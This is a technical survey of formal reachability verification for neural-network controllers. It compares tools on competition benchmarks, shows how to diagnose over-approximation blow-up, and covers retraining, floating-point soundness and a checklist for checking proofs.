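The α,β-CROWN baseline of 2023 and CROWN-Reach both combine CROWN-style bounds with Flow\*. The baseline passed intervals between the two and failed on benchmark 6 with the sigmoid controller after 218 seconds. CROWN-Reach links them symbolically and proved the matching Tora property in 7 seconds. The machine and other parts of the software also differ, but the result agrees with the scalar loop.

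### The benchmarks that nobody has solved

Docking has simple plant equations, linear in the state and the thrust, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute its difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. It is also difficult because the initial set includes states close to that limit. At position (70, 70) with velocity (0.28, 0.28), the craft's speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403. An error of about 0.005 in each velocity component would use up the margin, so the proof can fail almost immediately if the enclosure loses the relation between velocity and thrust.

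JuliaReach proved the property with the velocity range halved to ±0.14. The highest initial speed is then 0.198, which is below the limit at any position, and the margin at the same corner grows from 0.007 to 0.205. CORA's reachable set exploded over time while the simulations stayed stable, so the speed limit cannot be its only obstacle.

Wang and colleagues' docking proof covers 120 control steps but does not settle this benchmark. Its initial positions span two units instead of 36, its initial velocity is a single point, and its network has 64 neurons per layer instead of 256.

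In CartPole, the network computes a new control input every 0.02 seconds, 500 times in total, and the specification requires most state variables to shrink by a factor of about 50 or 100. If an enclosure became only 1 per cent wider relative to the true set at every control step, it would be 145 times too wide after 500 steps. Sasaki and colleagues also suggest that frequent control steps make the enclosures looser.

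### When high-order enclosures pay

Wang and colleagues expect functional enclosures to do better on large initial sets, nonlinear plants and long horizons. Much of the advantage on large initial sets comes from the computation needed to split them. The error of a first-order enclosure of a smooth function falls with the square of the interval's width, while a third-order enclosure starts with a smaller error but uses longer polynomials.

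For example, the third-order Taylor expansion of tanh on [−0.5, 0.5] has a remainder of 0.011, and the first-order expansion has one of 0.091. Cutting the interval into three pieces brings the first-order remainder down to the same level. If m variables all need this treatment, there are 3ᵐ boxes. Multiplying two polynomials of order k in m variables, without computing the terms above order k, takes (2m+k)!/((2m)!·k!) products of coefficients. The amounts of work for one such multiplication are:

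| Uncertain variables | Boxes | First order, all boxes | Third order, one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 45 | 35 |
| 4 | 81 | 729 | 165 |
| 6 | 729 | 9,477 | 455 |

The two approaches are equal with one variable, but with six the higher order reduces the count by a factor of about 20. This count leaves out the work of bounding remainders, and a tool need not split every variable. It still shows why polynomials suit large initial sets in many dimensions.

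The quadrotor, with six uncertain initial variables, fits this pattern. CROWN-Reach used 1,024 boxes and took 104 times as long as CORA. JuliaReach used first-order models in the state variables without splitting, and needed an initial set a hundred times narrower. In POLAR's ablation, only the order-4 run finished at the full radius of 0.4. The tools also differ in their code, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the order.

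On very wide intervals, where Taylor remainders grow with the order, this advantage disappears unless the tool switches to another polynomial.

For long horizons, preserving the control input's dependence on the state matters more than the order of the enclosure. Near zero, the scalar loop halves the width of the true set at each step, while the interval method multiplies the width of its enclosure by 1.5. Splitting the initial interval into N boxes leaves this growth factor unchanged. Keeping each box no wider than the initial interval takes 58 boxes for 10 steps and 3,326 for 20. A first-order functional enclosure avoids this growth.

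Wang and colleagues' division into range and functional methods predicts performance poorly here. They class CORA as a range method, but its polynomial zonotopes also avoid the growth. CORA reached 25 verdicts in their test and proved the quadrotor property in 2026.

### When linear bounds with splitting win

Splitting is efficient when only a few variables cause most of the error. If one of six uncertain variables is split into three pieces, a first-order multiplication takes 39 coefficient products across all three pieces, compared with 455 for a third-order multiplication without splitting. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach split the six variables into 8, 8, 8, 2, 1 and 1 pieces, which gives 1,024 boxes instead of the 262,144 that eight pieces per variable would give. The boxes are independent, so a machine with many cores can process them in parallel.

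Splitting also suits ReLU controllers because of the kink at zero. Raising the polynomial order reduces the error there only slowly, but splitting a neuron's input interval at zero removes it, because ReLU is linear on each half. A tool that splits the initial set cannot place every cut at a neuron's kink, but smaller boxes leave fewer neurons whose input interval contains zero.

On Tora with the ReLU controller, CROWN-Reach needed 12 boxes and 2.9 seconds, less time than any other tool. JuliaReach, which also splits, needed 240 boxes. A network bound that is quick to compute is therefore not enough alone, and the interface to the plant probably accounts for part of the difference.

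On the double pendulum, CROWN-Reach proved the property for the less robust controller with 225 boxes, while CORA reached no verdict, even though the system's strong nonlinearity should favour high-order methods. Covering the initial set with small boxes is practical here because the system has only four state variables and the run lasts 20 control steps. Small boxes also make the plant's motion closer to linear, so nonlinearity alone does not decide which approach is better. JuliaReach used only 72 boxes but took 12 times as long as CROWN-Reach, partly because it processes them one after another.

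The controller can affect the running time as much as the method does. The two navigation controllers control the same robot and have the same architecture, but their weights differ because one had ordinary training and the other set-based training. CORA needed recursive splitting and 412 seconds for the first, but 2.3 seconds for the second. CROWN-Reach needed 640 boxes and 135 seconds for the first, and 25 boxes and 22.5 seconds for the second. CROWN-Reach was therefore about three times as fast as CORA on the first controller, but took about ten times as long on the second.

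## When the computed set blows up

On hard problems, a reachability run often ends with a set too wide to prove anything, even though simulated trajectories from the same initial set stay close together. The extra width then comes from over-approximation, which can start in the network's enclosure, in the plant's flowpipes, or at the interface that passes states and control inputs between them. Each source needs a different remedy, so it helps to find the source before changing any settings.

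### Finding the source

A useful log contains three remainder widths for every control step: the state's when the network reads it, the control input's, and the state's at the end of the last flowpipe. It should also contain the total width of the set and the spread of some simulated trajectories. For the scalar loop from the first section with first-order Taylor models, the log reads:

| Width | Step 1 | Step 2 |
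|---|---|---|
| State remainder at the start | 0 | 0.00191 |
| Control input remainder | 0.00382 | 0.00291 |
| State remainder at the end | 0.00191 | 0.00336 |
| Whole set at the end | 0.1233 | 0.0682 |
| Exact set at the end | 0.1214 | 0.0650 |

The control input's remainder mixes new error from the network with old error that the network has passed on. Two extra runs separate them:

1. Enclose the network again with the state's remainder set to zero. The remainder that the control input still has is the network's own error.
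2. Compute the flowpipes again with the remainders of the state and the control input both set to zero. The remainder at the end is the plant's own error.
3. Subtract the effect of these two errors from the logged remainder at the end of the step. What is left is old error that the loop has carried along.

The extra runs do not produce valid enclosures, so they serve only for diagnosis. In step 2 of the scalar loop, the network's own error is 0.00105, which adds about 0.0005 to the state, and the plant adds nothing. The other 0.0028 is error carried over from earlier, a third of which re-entered through the control input even though the state already contained it. This suggests that the problem is at the interface, and the remedy is a symbolic remainder or shrink wrapping.

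Checking only the remainders can miss an interface fault. If a tool gives the control input its own variable, the scalar loop has no remainder, but the set still widens at every step. The sign of this fault is that the set's total width grows while the simulated trajectories converge.

Plots of the set can also fail to show the problem until it is too late. In *Towards Verification-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems*, Fan, Huang and colleagues analysed a car with Verisig, and Verisig stopped while its sets still looked tight. When they monitored the run, they found that the remainder exploded in the next control step. Exponential growth can produce this pattern. For example, a remainder of 10⁻⁶ that grows by a factor of 1.5 per step is still below 0.1 at step 28, but reaches 1 after about 34 steps.

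On a logarithmic scale, growth by a constant factor appears as a straight line and suggests that linear maps are amplifying old error. An upward bend suggests that the remainder has become large enough to widen the neurons' input intervals, which creates new error at a growing rate.

### Causes and remedies

| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Order too low | Truncated terms make up most of the new error | Raise the order, or use another method for the network |
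| Time step too long | The plant's own error is large and falls sharply with a shorter step | Shorten the step, or raise the order in time |
| Initial set too wide | The blow-up disappears on a small box around the centre | Split the initial set |
| Neurons at a kink or in a steep region | A few neurons with wide input intervals produce most of the network's error | Use Bernstein polynomials there, or split |
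| Large Lipschitz constant | The control input's remainder is large even on small boxes | Use a tighter network enclosure, or retrain |
| Lost link between state and control input | The set widens while simulations converge | Let both use the same variables |

Raising the Taylor model's order helps only up to a point, as POLAR's quadrotor experiments showed. Shen and Chou note that linear Taylor models are often too loose inside a network and higher-order ones too slow to compute. They attribute the looseness to the forward pass, which encloses each layer without considering the layers after it. They therefore keep the order low and enclose the network with CROWN's backward pass.

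Halving the time step tests whether it is the cause. With order k in time, this cuts the error of each segment by a factor of about 2ᵏ⁺¹ but doubles the number of segments, so the plant's own error over a control step should fall by a factor of about 2ᵏ. If it falls much less, the cause lies elsewhere, for example in products of the initial-state variables that the arithmetic truncates.

A neuron with a large remainder may have little effect on the output, so it is better to rank neurons by their remainder multiplied by the slope of the control input with respect to that neuron. For ReLU, only neurons whose input interval contains zero can appear in this ranking. For tanh, the neurons to look for are those with input intervals around zero that reach beyond about ±1.5, where Taylor expansions stop converging.

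Fan and colleagues tested the effect of the Lipschitz constant L directly. For plant 1 of ReachNN's benchmarks, they trained three controllers for each of three tools. All nine imitated the same optimal controller, but their Lipschitz constants differed widely.

| Tool | Small L | Medium L | Large L |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReachNN | 9.34: proved, 1,063 s | 100: unknown, 6,668 s | 390: failed after 5 steps, 13 hours |
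| Verisig | 11.3: failed after 22 steps | 100: failed after 14 steps | 400: failed after 5 steps |
| Sherlock | 8.3: proved, 6 s | 50: proved, 6 s | 93.6: proved, 6 s |

ReachNN's error bound contains the controller's Lipschitz constant L, so its sensitivity to L is expected. Verisig does not use L but still failed earlier as L grew. Sherlock's sets hardly changed, and Fan and colleagues conclude that most of the blow-up comes from how the enclosure is constructed, not from the controller's behaviour. The evidence is limited, since the Sherlock results cover only ReLU networks with L at most 93.6. Still, a large L is a reason to try another network enclosure before changing the controller.

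### Splitting the initial set

If the computed set doesn't blow up when the analysis starts from a small box around the centre of the initial set, splitting the initial set should help. Cutting each of m uncertain variables into k pieces gives kᵐ boxes, so the choice of which variables to cut matters more than the number of pieces. A variable whose initial value is a single point needs no cuts.

The best variable to split may not be the widest, because Taylor models carry linear terms exactly and only nonlinear effects produce error. In the 2026 competition settings listed by Sasaki and colleagues, the unicycle benchmark starts with two positions that are each 0.05 wide and an angle that is 0.01 wide. JuliaReach cuts the angle into seven pieces and one position into three, and leaves the other position whole. The angle enters the equations through a sine and a cosine, and over ten seconds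 a small error in direction becomes a large error in position.

The best split also depends on the tool. All four variables of the double pendulum start in intervals of the same width. CROWN-Reach cuts the two angles into five pieces each and the two angular velocities into three each. JuliaReach cuts the angles into two pieces each, the first angular velocity into three and the second into six.

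To find which uncertain variable to split first, one can rerun the analysis once for each variable, with that variable's initial value fixed at its midpoint, and stop at the step where the original run failed. The variable to split first is the one that shrinks the remainder at that step the most when fixed.

A uniform grid wastes work when only part of the initial set is difficult. Branch and bound analyses the whole set first, splits it only if the analysis fails, and repeats this for every piece that fails. Suppose two variables must each be divided into sixteenths, but only in one corner of the set. A uniform grid needs 256 runs. If every failed box is cut into four, branch and bound needs 17, one for the whole set and four at each of four levels. If the whole set is equally difficult, it needs 341 runs, more than the grid. Stopping a run when its remainder exceeds a limit can reduce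 this extra work.

A tool can also restart a failed run partway through by restricting the variables of the last good Taylor model to half their domain. This avoids recomputing the earlier steps, but the remainder already accumulated for the wide set stays the same size. Restarting from time zero takes longer but gives a tighter result.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, extend branch and bound beyond the initial set. They unroll the loop over the whole horizon into one computational graph and pass linear bounds through it. Their algorithm, CLIPPER, can split the initial set, the state at any later step, or the input of a single neuron. Splitting a later state tightens the enclosures of all the plant's nonlinear functions that depend on it. Splitting a ReLU neuron at zero makes it linear on each side, but this alone may not tighten the result, because bound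 propagation does not pass the new constraint to the other neurons. The verifier β-CROWN solves this by adding the constraint to the bounds with an optimised multiplier, as in Lagrangian relaxation.

The navigation controllers have 128 ReLU neurons and act 30 times, so the unrolled graph contains 3,840 ReLUs. This allows too many possible splits to try them all, so the method uses a heuristic to choose among them. Akinwande and colleagues report significant improvements over existing tools. Their systems evolve in discrete time, so the proofs do not cover the motion between steps. *ReachLipBnB* (2022) is an earlier branch-and-bound method based on Lipschitz bounds.

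The pieces of an initial set are independent, so a tool can analyse them in parallel. JuliaReach processed the 72 boxes of the double pendulum one after another, at about 11.5 seconds each. On the competition's 64 cores, the boxes would need two rounds, or about 23 seconds, if every box took equally long and the cores did not slow each other down. More cores do not make up for losing the dependence of the control input on the state, because the number of boxes then grows exponentially with the number of control steps.

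### Retraining the controller

Sometimes it takes less work to change the network than to improve its enclosure. Huang and colleagues reduced the Lipschitz constant of their cart-pendulum controller from 874.5 to 14.7 by training a new network on inputs and outputs of the old one, with a penalty added to the loss. The penalty was λ·‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖⋯, the product of the weight matrices' norms times a chosen factor λ. The enclosure became much tighter, but the new network also had three layers of 50 neurons, while the old one had layers of 100, 1, 2, 1 and 2, so the penalty may not explain the whole improvement.

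Fan and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and generalized the idea into a procedure called verification-aware distillation. The old network labels randomly chosen states, so the original training data are not needed. Training minimizes both the new network's difference from the old one and its Lipschitz constant. When the gradients of these two objectives roughly agree, the update follows the bisector of the angle between them. When they conflict, the update follows the gradient of the difference, without the component that would change the Lipschitz constant. Once the difference is within a set tolerance, the Lipschitz constant gets priority.

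They tried this on a car that has to turn through a corridor and pass an obstacle. ReachNN gave the following results:

| Lipschitz constant | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 244.3 (original) | enclosure touches an obstacle at step 15 | 13 hours |
| 100.0 | enclosure touches a wall at step 34 | 13,765 s |
| 13.1 | proved at step 40 | 4,657 s |

The simulations suggested that all three controllers were safe. Verisig failed on three similar tanh controllers, even on one with L = 17.1, though it got further with smaller constants.

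Fan and colleagues then built distillation into ReachNN\* as an option for inconclusive runs. On the reach-avoid problem that had run for 12,718 seconds without a conclusive result, the tool proved the property for the retrained controller in 103 seconds. Retraining took 245 seconds on average across their benchmarks. Retraining can save time even when the tool can prove the property for the original controller. For plant 6 with the ReLU controller, the analysis time fell from 1,126 to 12 seconds.

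Set-based training builds verifiability into the controller from the start. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, surround every state seen in training with a small box and pass the whole box through the controller as a zonotope. The loss rewards good control at the centre of the output set and penalises the logarithm of the set's width. This kind of training produced the more robust of the competition's two navigation controllers, which CORA verified in 2.3 seconds, compared with 412 for the conventional one. Wendl and colleagues had found the same pattern across four tools:

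| Training | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 423 s | 130 s | not proved | not proved |
| Set-based | 2.0 s | 21 s | 4.5 s | 1,903 s |

These tools represent sets in different ways, so the benefit does not depend on verifying with the zonotopes used in training. Adversarial training, which uses individual worst-case inputs, made controllers robust against the attacks used in training but did not improve their verified performance. On the navigation task, ten epochs took 2.35 seconds with conventional training, 4.35 seconds with set-based training, and 12.4 seconds with set-based training in which the network that estimates future rewards also processes sets.

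Retraining can make a controller perform worse. The car with L = 13.1 turned more slowly and passed closer to the obstacle. Fan and colleagues allowed a mean squared difference of 0.05 from the original controller, or a typical difference of 0.22 on a steering range from −1 to 1. Wendl and colleagues found that their most robust quadrotor controller reached its goal later, and that such controllers can do worse than conventional ones when disturbances are small or absent. A retrained controller therefore needs new performance tests as well as a proof.

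The proof covers only the new network. It would extend to the old one if the largest difference between the two were known and added to the control input's remainder. But distillation limits only the average difference at sampled states, and bounding the largest difference still requires enclosing the old network. Any later fine-tuning also requires a new proof. Retraining does not guarantee that verification will succeed, and Wendl and colleagues state that verification remains necessary.

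### Diagnosing the docking benchmark

The 2026 docking benchmark shows how such a diagnosis might go. CORA's reachable set exploded, but the random runs that CORA simulates before attempting a proof seemed stable and showed no sign of a real violation.

The plant is unlikely to cause the blowup, because its equations are linear and its motion is slow, so the flowpipes add almost no error. Without any thrust, the set of positions along one axis would widen from 36 to about 59 in 40 seconds, because the initial velocities differ by up to 0.56. Even if the thrust could take any value between −1 and 1 at every moment, the width would reach only about 200. A wider set would mean the network's enclosure allows thrusts outside this range. If the actuator has such a limit, the tool can restrict the enclosure to that range.

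The remaining possible causes are the network and the interface. The controller has two layers of 256 tanh neurons, so each control step can add 512 error terms. CORA has to merge most of them to keep its polynomial zonotopes manageable, and merging can destroy the link between velocity and thrust. For example, suppose the thrust falls by 1 for every unit of velocity, the spacecraft has a mass of 12, and a control step lasts one second. The controller then multiplies the range of velocities by 11/12 per step, which leaves 3 per cent of it after 40 steps. An enclosure without the link multiplies the range by 13/12 per step, so after 40 steps it is 25 times its initial width.

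The initial set is also wide in the velocities, where width matters. In the similar docking problem that Wang and colleagues solved, the controller divides positions by 1,000 and doubles velocities before they enter the network. If the competition's controller uses the same scaling, the network receives positions in intervals 0.036 wide and velocities in intervals 1.12 wide, so almost all the curvature that the enclosure has to cover would come from the velocities. JuliaReach's partial proof fits this explanation, since it needed a smaller range only for the velocities.

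Sasaki and colleagues do not report remainder widths, so finding the cause would require two more runs of CORA. The first would start from a single velocity. If the set still blows up, the likely cause is the merging of error terms, and the remedy is to keep more of them. If the set stays tight, the velocity ranges are too wide, and a second run would split each range into four pieces, giving 16 boxes.

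The boxes at the highest speeds would still be difficult. At position (70, 70), a thrust error of 0.06 on both axes for one second would use up the margin below the speed limit. At (106, 106) the margin is about 15 times as large, so branch and bound should also split these boxes by position, starting with the positions closest to the target.

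## What a verified, unknown or falsified result establishes

CORA's docking run returned "unknown", which does not establish whether the spacecraft respects its speed limit from every initial state or breaks it from some. An unknown result can come from a loose enclosure or from a lack of time. Li and colleagues note that α,β-CROWN also returns an inconclusive result when it reaches its time limit.

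The scalar loop from the first section can produce all three verdicts. Its true states after two control steps fill the set [0.1065, 0.1716], and the first-order enclosure is [0.1043, 0.1725]. Suppose the specification requires the state at that time to stay below a limit:

- With a limit of 0.173, the whole enclosure lies below it, and the tool has verified the property.
- With a limit of 0.172, every true state is still below it, but the enclosure is not. The result is "unknown". The second-order enclosure ends at 0.1717 and verifies the property.
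- With a limit of 0.17, the enclosure crosses it again, which proves nothing. But the trajectory from 0.6 ends at 0.1716, and a rigorous computation of that one trajectory falsifies the property.

A "verified" result covers every initial state in the set, but only up to the time bound. The cruise control benchmark covers the first five seconds after the car ahead starts to brake. By then, according to Sasaki and colleagues' equations, that car has slowed from 32 to about 23 and is still braking, so the proof does not cover the rest of the manoeuvre. "Falsified" means that at least one initial state leads to a violation, though the others may be safe.

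### Falsifying with a rigorous trajectory

An ordinary simulation only approximates the solution of a differential equation, so a simulated violation might be a numerical error. CORA therefore simulates random runs first and, if one violates the specification, repeats that run with reachability analysis. JuliaReach picks an initial point, often a corner of the initial set, and computes flowpipes around its trajectory. A safety violation is certain if the entire enclosure at some moment lies outside the safe set. If the property is to reach a target, the enclosure must miss the target during the whole time window.

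In the scalar loop, the whole set's flowpipe gives a box for the initial state 0.6 that straddles the limit of 0.17, so it doesn't establish which side of the limit the trajectory is on. A new run from 0.6 alone has no initial uncertainty, so its enclosure can be almost as narrow as the rounding errors.

Falsification also works with loose settings. JuliaReach falsified the double pendulum's "more robust" controller in 0.4 seconds with a tolerance of 10⁻², starting from the corner of the initial set where all four variables are 1.3. It used a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ to verify the other controller. CROWN-Reach found a violation from the same corner by plain simulation. A simulated violation is strong evidence when the margin is large, but it is not a proof, and both tools print the same "falsified" mark.

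### Rounding and estimated constants

A "verified" result is guaranteed only if every interval operation rounds outward. The interval calculation in the first section used [−0.537050, −0.379949] as the controller's range over [0.4, 0.6], with the ends rounded to the nearest sixth decimal. The true control input at 0.4 is −0.37994896 to eight decimals, about 4·10⁻⁸ above the upper end, so the interval misses it. Rounding outward gives an upper end of −0.379948.

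Rounding errors cause the same problem around the sixteenth digit. The first version of CORA's interval arithmetic, for example, ignored them. Errors this small will rarely change a verdict with a margin of 10⁻³, but without outward rounding the proof does not rule it out.

An estimate of a Lipschitz constant must also be no smaller than the true value. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, distinguishes power iteration, which approaches the spectral norm of a weight matrix from below, from Gram iteration, which approaches it from above. For the matrix diag(1, 0.99), whose norm is 1, power iteration that starts from a vector with equal components first returns 0.995. A sampled error bound that uses this number is too small. A correct constant still does not give a valid bound if the formula that uses it is wrong, as with ReachNN's bound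 for several variables.

### The network that runs on the device

Most verifiers bound the output that a network would have in exact arithmetic. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that this does not bound the output of the deployed network, which computes in floating point. They argue that no state-of-the-art verifier they know of soundly bounds the deployed network's output.

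The result depends on the number format and the order of operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 10⁸ + 1 − 10⁸ gives 0 when computed from left to right, because representable numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart. Computing 10⁸ − 10⁸ + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may determine the order at run time.

To see how much this matters for image classifiers, Murray tested a formally verified program that certifies, in exact arithmetic, that no change to an image up to a given size can alter its class. For three 32-bit networks, Murray found false certificates, but only for changes between about 4·10⁻⁸ and 2·10⁻⁶ in size. In 16-bit arithmetic, the range was 4·10⁻⁴ to 9·10⁻³. For the change sizes normally used in such tests, 0.141 to 0.3, a search of the test images found no false certificates.

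Murray then added 10⁶ to every neuron in the last hidden layer of one network and cancelled the effect in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in floating point it makes rounding errors about a million times larger. The network still classified 98.33 per cent of the test images correctly, and the program certified 9,549 of 10,000 images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. Someone who receives a controller from an untrusted source therefore cannot assume that rounding is harmless.

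To account for rounding in a control loop, one can bound the largest rounding deviation over the state box and add it to the control input's remainder. Murray's bounds cover ReLU but not tanh or the sigmoid, which many controllers in this field use and whose floating-point implementations add their own errors.

### The plant, the sensor and the clock

The other assumptions concern the physical system. The first-order enclosure of the scalar loop verifies the limit of 0.173 at time 1. The table shows where the trajectory from 0.6 ends when each assumption fails on its own.

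| What differs from the model | State at time 1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1716 |
| Controller output truncated to multiples of 1/128 | 0.1742 |
| Each control input takes effect 0.05 late, and is zero before that | 0.1768 |
| Sensor reads 0.01 too low | 0.1780 |
| Constant disturbance of 0.01 in the plant | 0.1793 |
| Controller responds continuously, without a hold | 0.2321 |

The proof is correct for the loop as modelled, but every deviation breaks the limit. The first deviation corresponds to a signed 8-bit output, a plausible format for an embedded device. A proof can cover the sensor, disturbance and timing errors only if the model includes a range for each. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) addresses state uncertainty differently, by solving a partial differential equation for the worst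 case.

Benchmark models can differ greatly from real machines. The competition's pendulums have no friction and a gravitational constant of 1. Its airplane has a mass of 1 and moments of inertia of 1, and the model treats the aerodynamic forces as part of the control forces. Three tools falsified the specification for this airplane model, but that does not show that a real aircraft would violate it.

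### When the question answered is not the question asked

The last row of the table shows that immrax's assumption of continuous feedback can reverse a result. With a limit of 0.2, the sampled scalar loop satisfies the specification from every initial state, but the continuous loop violates it from the initial state 0.6. The same reversal occurs on the competition's single pendulum.

The wording of a specification can also be ambiguous. The attitude control benchmark requires that the system not reach an unsafe set, but its description then gives the aim as showing that this specification "does not hold". This wording may explain why immrax's table and text contradict each other.

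CORA's results table has a tick for CartPole, with an asterisk on the benchmark's name. The proof covers only a smaller initial set, in which the cart starts at most 0.04 from the centre, while the benchmark allows 0.1.

VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance benchmark, requires safety for every acceleration the pilot may choose, with up to three choices at each of ten steps. CORA and CROWN-Reach fix one strategy in advance, either always the middle acceleration or always the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. JuliaReach tests only the middle acceleration. For an initial climb rate of −22.5, CORA verified safety with the middle acceleration and falsified it with the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder.

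The falsified result answers the original question because a pilot may make exactly those choices. The verified result leaves it open because, even at −19.5, where both strategies are safe, a mixture of choices could trigger different advisories. There are at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of choices, and checking them all at CORA's 0.12 seconds per run would take about two hours.

The unicycle benchmark includes a disturbance within ±10⁻⁴. JuliaReach models it as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover a disturbance that varies over time. The effect is probably small compared with the target's speed range of ±0.3.

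The competition also defines discrete-time versions of its benchmarks by forward Euler integration, x(k+1) = x(k) + f(x(k))·Δt. Their verdicts can differ from those for the continuous plant in either direction:

- For the frictionless oscillator x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = −x₁, each Euler step multiplies the amplitude by √(1 + Δt²). With Δt = 0.1, the amplitude is 2.7 times too large after 20 time units, which can falsify a safe system.
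- For the unstable plant x′ = x, Euler steps of 0.1 multiply the state by 6.73 in two time units, while the true factor is 7.39. A proof for the discrete version can therefore miss a real violation.

### Checking the tool

Reachability tools are large programs, and some contain errors. Wang and colleagues traced three crashes of RINO to divisions by zero. A crash does not affect soundness because it produces no verdict. In the same tests, CORA's enclosures for the quadrotor missed simulated trajectories, which is a serious fault. Anyone can repeat this check by simulating many trajectories and testing whether the enclosure contains them. A trajectory clearly outside the enclosure reveals an error in the tool or the model, but finding none does not prove the tool correct.

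A stronger safeguard is a certificate that a small, separate program can check. Taylor-model flowpipes suit this well, because confirming a remainder takes one application of the Picard operator, however many guesses it took to find. Sasaki and colleagues describe no such certificates for the four tools in the 2026 competition. Researchers have built certified proof checkers for networks on their own, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) cites several.

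Formal proof reduces what must be trusted but does not eliminate it. The program that Murray attacked was formally verified, and it failed because its theorem assumed exact arithmetic in the network. Murray's own theory has a machine-checked proof in the proof assistant Rocq, but the experiments used a separate Python implementation that has no such proof.

### A checklist for a finished proof

1. Compare the initial set with the specification, interval by interval. Look for shrunken ranges, footnotes, and parameters that the tool held fixed.
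2. Check the horizon, and whether the proof covers the motion between sampling times or only the sampling times themselves.
3. Read the property as the tool received it. Note whether the system must reach or avoid the set, at which times, and in which variables.
4. Check the model's equations, parameters and units, along with the hold, the delays, and the ranges for noise and disturbances. The VerticalCAS description lists an advisory to descend at 1,500 feet per second, which is faster than sound. The intended unit is presumably feet per minute.
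5. Identify the controller file, for instance by a checksum, and compare its outputs with those of the deployed network at a few hundred states. Include the steps around the network. The Tora controller with ReLU neurons subtracts 10 from its output, and leaving that out gives a different controller. The competition distributes most networks in several file formats, so a conversion error is possible too.
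6. Record the tool's version and settings, including polynomial orders, tolerances and splits. Find out whether that version rounds outward and whether its Lipschitz constants are upper bounds, and look for known soundness errors.
7. Run the repeatability package. The competition uses Docker images, which bundle a tool with the software it needs, and publishes the code and results. A successful rerun shows that the program produces the stated output. To test whether the output is correct, run a second tool that uses a different set representation on the same files.
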